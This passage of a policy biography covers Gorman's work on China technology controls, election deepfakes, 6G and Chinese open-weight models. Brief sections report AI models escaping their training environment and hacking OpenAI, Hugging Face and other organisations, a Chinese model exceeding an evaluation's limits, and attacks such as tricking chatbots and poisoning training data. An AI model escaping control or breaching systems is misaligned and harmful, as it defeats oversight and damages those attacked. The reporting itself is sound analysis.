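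Biotechnology looked the hardest to control. Its inputs range from genetic material and data to software, molecules and DNA sequencers, and China's industry was already so advanced that the United States depended on it for drug ingredients.

### BGI

Gorman's main example of failed controls was BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In December 2012 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, cleared BGI to buy Complete Genomics of California. Gorman told the House committee that the decision had "fueled BGI's global rise". Neal Dunn, a Republican on that committee, recounted a 2021 Reuters report that BGI had developed a prenatal test with the Chinese military and used it to collect genetic data. More than 8 million women had taken such tests.

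The Commerce Department later put several BGI affiliates on the Entity List because their genetic work might aid surveillance or reach military programmes. However, Gorman noted that most of BGI's more than 200 subsidiaries worldwide were not on the list.

BGI has said it would never take part in human rights abuses. It also said its American subsidiary mainly provided research services and obeyed US privacy rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to 'cut off' US outbound investment in China biotech firms*. Gorman had named a second company, WuXi AppTec, as a source of genetic data for China. WuXi AppTec said it had no human genomics business and collected no such data.

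Gorman called the affair "a complete failure of imagination". The criticism is fair, but it benefits from hindsight. A reviewer who blocked every purchase that might matter in ten years would block many harmless ones. Tara O'Toole, another witness before the House committee, drew a different lesson, saying in BioCentury's *It's time to get real about U.S. biocompetitiveness* that the United States should have built the world's biggest gene bank itself. Gorman's proposal for a joint genome project was partly an answer to that, since it would let democracies pool genetic data without copying China's methods.

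In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to stop restricted companies from avoiding its restrictions through subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which a restricted company held at least half the shares. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to *AI and the American Dream* (2026) by David Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council.

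### Enforcement and allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Gorman argued that its budget had not kept up with its work. In its 2023 budget request, the bureau had listed more than $53 million in unfunded needs. For 2024, the bureau asked for a $31 million increase, but $16.9 million of that only covered inflation, which left about $14 million for new work. Gorman asked Congress to grant the full increase and add another $14 million for needs the request had left out.

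She also wanted the bureau to have better tools, such as software that links companies to their owners and flags new shell companies, and location tags in controlled hardware. To show what such software could do, she cited an Army system that had cut staff hours by 88 percent. That figure came from the company that sold the software, and the Army was using it to track its own spare parts, not companies trying to avoid detection.

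That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) blamed the bureau's outlook more than its budget, calling on its "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" to give up a 1990s free-trade mentality. Both complaints could be true, but more money would not help much if officials kept approving the wrong licences. The staff shortage persisted, and in Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025), witnesses at a November hearing still list it among the obstacles to enforcement.

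Gorman's most distinctive proposal was a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center. It would bring together the national laboratories, the Pentagon, industry and the intelligence agencies to find chokepoints and estimate what controlling them would cost the American economy. Teams would play the two sides in economic war games, as they do in the Pentagon's military ones. The centre could sit in the Commerce Department, with a link to the director of national intelligence. It would have helped in the lidar case, where American officials relied on an old Chinese list. Krishnamoorthi credited Gorman with the idea when he closed the July hearing, but none of the six bills that Feith recommended to the Senate in June 2026 would create such a centre.

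The rest of her Senate recommendations concerned allies. If the United States alone stops selling a product, foreign competitors may take over the sales, which would cost American companies money without hurting China. Gorman's model for avoiding this was a 2018 law on foreign investment. Under it, Washington shared information with allies, helped them set up their own screening, and offered lighter review to investors from countries that did it well. By October 2023, 21 EU members had screening systems, up from 11 in 2017. She called this a "resounding success", although the EU had also been pressing its members to adopt screening. She wanted similar help for allies on export controls and outbound investment, joint forecasting with close partners, and a shared way to measure how far each country depended on Chinese technology.

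### Networks and apps

In February 2024 Gorman testified to a House subcommittee on the subject of her first reports. Her testimony, *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, extended the argument about 5G to the devices that people connect to it. A car that plans its own route home also has data on when its owner visits a doctor and where the children play soccer. She cited one projection that the market for suppliers of connected devices would reach $500 billion in sales by 2030, and another that the devices could bring the whole economy up to $12.6 trillion in benefits. She argued that espionage, or the fear of it, could deprive the United States of part of those benefits.

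This added to her earlier argument for trusted suppliers free from authoritarian control. Her newest evidence was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that had spent up to five years inside American networks, preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. The case is good evidence of Beijing's intentions but weaker evidence for replacing Chinese equipment, because the hackers did not need Chinese-built networks to break in.

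By then the United States was funding alternatives to Huawei as well as warning against it. Its development finance agency had committed up to $500 million to a Vodafone-led network in Ethiopia without Huawei or ZTE equipment, and $190 million to a cable linking Singapore, Indonesia and the United States. Chinese companies still supplied more than half of the 5G equipment installed in Europe in 2022. Gorman asked Congress to fund international 6G research centres, order a security assessment of 6G, reward companies that buy certified devices, and pass a privacy law requiring data brokers to register and disclose foreign ties. In April 2024 Congress passed a narrower measure barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive information to China and other adversaries.

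The same package of laws required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Gorman had favoured a forced sale a year earlier, in evidence to an Australian Senate committee on April 20, 2023. In *China's Influence Operations*, Gorman (2023) warned that Beijing could obtain users' data and quietly change what they saw. TikTok staff reportedly had a "heating" button that could make a video go viral. She thought a ban would be hard to impose on an app with 150 million American users. She preferred a common framework, like the one she proposed to the US-China Commission that June, to playing "whack a mole" with one app at a time. Senator David Shoebridge pointed out that Russia had used Facebook and other American platforms in 2016, a problem that selling TikTok would not fix. Gorman agreed, but said that those companies had since improved and that owning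 the algorithm gave a government more power. In August the committee made 17 recommendations. VOA reported that one was to extend a ban on TikTok on government devices to the Chinese app WeChat. According to AdNews' *Senate inquiry unhappy with TikTok's answers on foreign interference*, TikTok welcomed the absence of a general ban and said that most of the recommendations seemed to apply equally to all platforms, an approach Gorman had not wanted.

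### Do chip controls work?

Critics of chip controls say the controls push China to build its own industry sooner. A Chinese company that can buy American chips has less reason to support a local supplier, and American companies can spend what they earn in China on research. Gregory Allen (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave the Senate evidence on both sides in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He supports the controls but has criticised how officials carried them out.

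Some of his evidence supports the critics. When Washington cut off ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point and told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019, fear of future controls led the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers to assign more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology, although no significant controls applied to YMTC yet.

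Allen replied that wanting to replace foreign technology does not make a country able to do so. China came to dominate solar panels and made rapid gains in electric cars without American export controls to spur it. In chips, where the controls are strictest, its leading manufacturer, SMIC, had been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation because it could not buy the most advanced machines. Allen was careful not to claim that controls would have stopped China in solar panels or cars, but the comparison counts against the idea that controls drive Chinese self-sufficiency.

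Figures from 2026 support the same conclusion. Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States that year. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. So far the critics seem right about China's motives but wrong about its results, though a few years is a short time to judge an effort of this size.

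Smuggling is a more serious problem for the controls. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith took smuggling as a sign that the controls were "biting". It does show that Chinese buyers cannot get enough chips legally, but also that many of them get around the controls.

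American policy left other gaps. In its last days, the Biden administration restricted remote access to chips, but the Trump administration undid the rule and had not replaced it by June 2026. For about a year, Chinese companies could apparently buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, until the Commerce Department said on May 31, 2026 that these purchases needed a licence. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December. No H200s had reached China by April 2026, but Feith thought that might be because Beijing did not want them.

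Gorman's warning about acting alone has proved most accurate for chipmaking equipment, which Japanese and Dutch companies kept selling to China, undercutting their American competitors. The bills before the Senate in June 2026 would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls, close the cloud loophole, and require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggled chips, similar to the location tags Gorman had suggested.

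## Elections, frontier AI and Chinese open-weight models, 2023–2026

Gorman began to comment publicly on generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In spring 2023 she discussed it on BBC News and DW News, and on Face the Nation she advised viewers on how to recognise AI-generated images. That August she wrote an op-ed for The Hill about the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made to the White House. She objected that the commitments had no deadline, so the companies could fulfil them all too late for the November 2024 presidential election.

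### The election handbook

Local officials run American elections, often with little money. Gorman and Levine (2024) wrote *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* for them in February 2024. David Levine had once run elections in Ada County, Idaho.

They concentrated on two uses of AI. Hackers could use it to write convincing emails in fluent English, such as a message that seems to come from a state election office but contains a malicious link. Propagandists could use it to fabricate recordings. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio clip spread in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Millions heard it despite fact-checkers' efforts.

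Gorman and Levine thought that AI-enabled hackers were unlikely to stop people voting or change the count where officials used paper ballots and audits. They saw a larger danger in "perception hacking", in which an attacker only has to make people believe a break-in happened. A losing candidate could present a fabricated video as proof of fraud, and a local board could cite it as a reason not to certify the result. Candidates could also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. AI could multiply both threats against election workers and the public records requests that election deniers were already using to swamp their offices.

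Most of the 11 recommendations concern ordinary security and planning. Only a quarter of election websites used the .gov domain, which shows that the federal government has verified a site's owner. The handbook urges the rest to switch because AI makes real sites easier to imitate. It also recommends stronger passwords, a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, and keeping paper voter registration cards on hand. In 2020 a ransomware attack reportedly disabled the database that Hall County, Georgia, used to check signatures on postal ballots, and staff had to compare many signatures with the paper cards by hand.

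Other recommendations deal with expertise and public trust. States could add AI specialists to their "cyber navigator" programmes, which send security experts to help local offices. Illinois started the first such programme after Russian hackers got into its voter database in 2016. Officials could rehearse their response to a deepfake, as Arizona officials had done, and put the most frequently requested records in an online reading room.

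The most experimental idea was for election offices to try the content authenticity technology that Gorman had recommended to Congress in 2023, for example when filming tests of their voting machines. The technology records a video's origin, which helps viewers who check the record. But many genuine videos have no such record, so its absence is weak evidence that a video is fake. The rest of the advice would be worth following even if AI turned out to matter little.

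### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Gorman also led the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, an online map of election deepfakes that starts in September 2023, just before the Slovak vote. The team monitored news alerts and public databases for AI-generated images, audio and video about politicians, parties or voting. It included only items that had attracted international coverage or the attention of fact-checkers, and it required a second source for a story from a small local outlet. If several fakes carried the same message at about the same time, the team counted them as one.

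According to the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, the map grew to 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, and 39 percent of the elections in the period had a significant deepfake campaign. Audio appeared in 69 percent of cases, video in 55 percent and still images in 20 percent, and 44 percent of cases combined media.

The map shows what journalists and fact-checkers noticed, mostly in English. Many of the fakes first spread in WhatsApp groups, which outsiders cannot easily see, so the team probably missed some. The team found 36 cases in the American election and four in the British one, but the American campaign was much longer and drew more attention abroad. The total also includes artistic campaign material not meant to deceive, and the team found many of the images unconvincing.

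Deepfakes reached American voters in 2024. The Brennan Center describes robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote in the primary, as well as Russian fakes of Kamala Harris. But the effects seem to have been smaller than many predicted. In October the Atlantic Council (2024) reported that audiences were treating most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* calls the effects more benign than feared, and *Don't Panic Yet*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes the predictions of mass manipulation.

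A dataset at Princeton University, *WIRED data*, suggests one reason. It lists uses of AI in elections and the cost of doing the same thing without AI. For example, a Russian network circulated fake audio of Barack Obama that a voice actor could have recorded in an hour for $250. If deception was already cheap, AI removed a smaller obstacle than the warnings implied.

Gorman and Levine were right to draw attention to audio. The presidential race did not really test their warning about losing candidates using fabricated evidence, because Harris conceded. They worried most about the effect on public trust, which is the hardest to measure and cannot be determined by counting incidents.

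### GMF Technology and the end of ASD

Gorman still led ASD's technology and geopolitics team when the handbook came out. By October 2024, when she discussed the deepfake map on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Three Perspectives on Generative AI and Elections* (2024), she was managing director of the GMF Technology program.

ASD then left GMF to merge into the American branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and state-sponsored disinformation. ISD (2025) announced the merger on December 4, 2025. The two organisations had already built a tool that maps Russian propaganda networks. ISD's president, Sasha Havlicek, said that the sector "has been significantly weakened". The merger took effect on January 1, 2026, and ended ASD as a formal initiative, according to ASD's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*. It mainly combined the two groups' work on information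 operations. Gorman's technology work had already moved to GMF Technology.

An undated German Marshall Fund staff biography lists Gorman as managing director of GMF Technology. It is less certain that she still held the post in July 2026, because her testimony to Congress that month names no employer, and the law firm Wiley's account of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape*, describes her only as a former White House technology adviser.

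### The two risks in the July 2026 testimony

On July 22, 2026, Gorman (2026) spoke again to the House subcommittee she had addressed on network security two years earlier. She warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier for anyone in any country, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. She asked legislators to be clear about which of these risks a proposal was meant to reduce.

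On the first, she cited an April 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses, but somebody still has to fix them, and Gorman noted that American organisations leave flaws open even after the government has published them in a catalogue. She therefore expected attackers to benefit more, unless government and industry responded on a far larger scale than before.

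AI systems are also targets. An attacker can trick a chatbot into revealing confidential documents, or plant a hidden weakness in a model by corrupting its training data. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, increase the danger because users give them permission to act. Competitors can also violate an American model's terms of service by using its answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

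Gorman expected "world models" to add to all this. These are AI systems that learn how the physical world works, so that a robot could fold laundry or dispose of a bomb. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text on the internet, but developers of world models will need recordings of people doing things, such as janitors cleaning offices or workers assembling machines. This gives companies a reason to film more of daily life. Robots in homes and factories would then keep collecting data, and an intruder could learn much more from a breach. Simulated scenes might meet some of the need for data, a possibility she did not discuss.

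That summer also brought accidents that fit neither risk neatly, because no foreign government or criminal was behind them. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations the same month. Gorman's proposals for developers would still be relevant to such accidents, since the proposals cover safety testing as well as security.

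#### Mandatory duties and voluntary review

Gorman wanted Congress to set requirements for how developers build, test and release the most powerful models. She endorsed only Titles I and III of a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, calling them "a strong starting point". Those titles set out frameworks for governing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and for cybersecurity. She also proposed a centre where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI systems, like the centres that already exist for other cyber threats.

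At the hearing, she said Congress had to mandate cybersecurity standards for AI. Wiley's account points to a less regulatory alternative, in which companies work with the US standards agency to develop risk frameworks and tools.

By September 2026 the White House had also set up a review of AI models before their release. Welch describes the review as strident, if nominally voluntary. Because no AI statute required it, a later administration could drop it more easily than duties imposed by Congress.

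### 6G

The designers of 6G plan to build AI into the network itself, for example to detect attacks automatically. They also plan to use post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Major Chinese intrusions had come through telecommunications networks, so Gorman considered securing 6G as important as securing the AI applications that will run on it.

Many of her proposals were meant to speed up deployment. She cited the consultancy BCG's estimate that the United States would need 600 megahertz of mid-band radio spectrum for 6G by 2029 to keep its lead in mobile technology. She proposed that the Commerce Department move existing users out of those frequencies faster, that the Federal Communications Commission publish auction dates, and that researchers test ways for 5G and 6G to share spectrum.

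The others continue her 2020 work. She wanted to revive a group where allies would plan their strategy on 6G standards and watch for undue Chinese coordination. Allies would also build test networks together under Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. US development and export banks would help other countries buy secure equipment. She did not say how much this would cost, although Huawei's low prices had been the hardest problem for her earlier proposals.

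### Chinese open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release such models for free, and Gorman noted that some American start-ups use them to save money. The most advanced American models are mostly closed, so customers use them through the developer's service.

Gorman compared this with the early internet. Its basic protocol, TCP/IP, came out of DARPA-funded research in the 1970s, and American companies then built profitable private systems on that open foundation. She feared that China would now supply the open foundation for AI, especially in countries outside the rivalry, and that those countries would come to depend on it.

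She asked Congress to direct the FCC to adapt its Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that threaten national security, to AI. She proposed three tiers of restriction on Chinese models:

1. Federal and state governments and their contractors could not use them for government work.
2. Companies with valuable intellectual property, in fields such as telecommunications, quantum computing, pharmaceuticals and robotics, would get tax credits and faster security reviews if they chose alternatives.
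3. Other companies would get official guidance on how to host and test the models and what data to let them see.

Telecommunications companies would get incentives rather than face a ban, so they could keep using Chinese models outside government contracts, even though Gorman stressed the security of their networks.

#### What downloading changes

Much of Gorman's case against Huawei rested on the supplier's continuing control, through remote updates and the threat of switching a network off. Neither applies to a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The model stays the same until the company replaces it, the company's data need not go to China, and nobody in Beijing can withdraw the model. A chatbot app that sends every question to a Chinese server does carry these risks, and a rule that covers "models and applications" together can easily obscure the difference.

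Running a model locally does not make it safe, though. Anyone can examine its parameters, but these are billions of numbers that can't be read like source code. Gorman noted that bugs in such models are hard to find. A hidden flaw would matter most in an agent with permission to act on a company's systems. Her proposals for government testing and for security standards on American cloud services address this problem directly and would make sense for models from any country. The ban is a less precise remedy because it depends on where a developer is based.

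Another objection is cost. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, so a ban would make some contractors pay more or maintain two systems. Under Gorman's second tier, taxpayers would bear part of that cost. Her answer was to make the alternatives cheaper. She wanted incentives for low-cost American open-weight models, computing power for academic and non-profit developers, and a place for open models in the government's programme to promote AI exports. She also proposed an allied open-source consortium under Pax Silica to work with partners such as the European Union.

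The Trump administration had already moved in this direction. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the administration's support for open-source AI as a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers like Britain. Open models could also ease the European fear of an American "kill switch", which Gorman mentioned, because Washington could not switch off a model that Europeans had downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* shares her concern about China, warning that uncritical adoption of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. It also calls for Europe to build its own capacity, so an American-led consortium would be only part of the solution.

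More open American models would help with competition but could make cyberattacks easier. Once a developer releases a model, others can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes that developers release models in stages, with more openness for those they have shown to be safe. Gorman's mandatory testing could serve the same purpose if it came before release, but she did not say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep it closed.

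### Rivalry and safety talks with China

In May 2025 Gorman and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued the "yes" side in Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* Gorman said that an autocracy should not define the most important technologies of the era, and pointed to a model, evidently DeepSeek's, that changes the subject when people ask about Tiananmen Square. Susan Thornton, a former diplomat, answered that chip controls deprived American companies of a large market and strained relations with allies. Thornton's debate partner, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that the controls had so far prevented any real collaboration with China on AI safety.

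Triolo's point has become more important as models have become more capable. Welch's article for GMF, published on September 23, 2026, lists a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, among those that acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. Trump was about to receive Xi Jinping in Washington, and Welch argued that the two leaders should start building the channels they would need as the dangers grew. Welch had low expectations because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. Those differences would remain even without chip controls, so Triolo's explanation is at best partial.

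Gorman did not propose talks with Beijing in her testimony two months earlier, although she had supported unofficial talks with Chinese experts on nuclear and cyber security earlier in her career. She described China as a competitor and a source of intrusions, and discussed cooperation only with allies. To Welch, China is also a country that faces some of the same accidents. The two views are compatible, since governments can exchange warnings about dangerous models while restricting trade in chips. But governments have limited attention, and measuring success by who leads gives each side a reason to suspect the other's safety proposals.

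Others were more pessimistic than Welch. In *AI Safety*, published two days earlier, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had predicted little agreement. After the summit, Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that both governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action.
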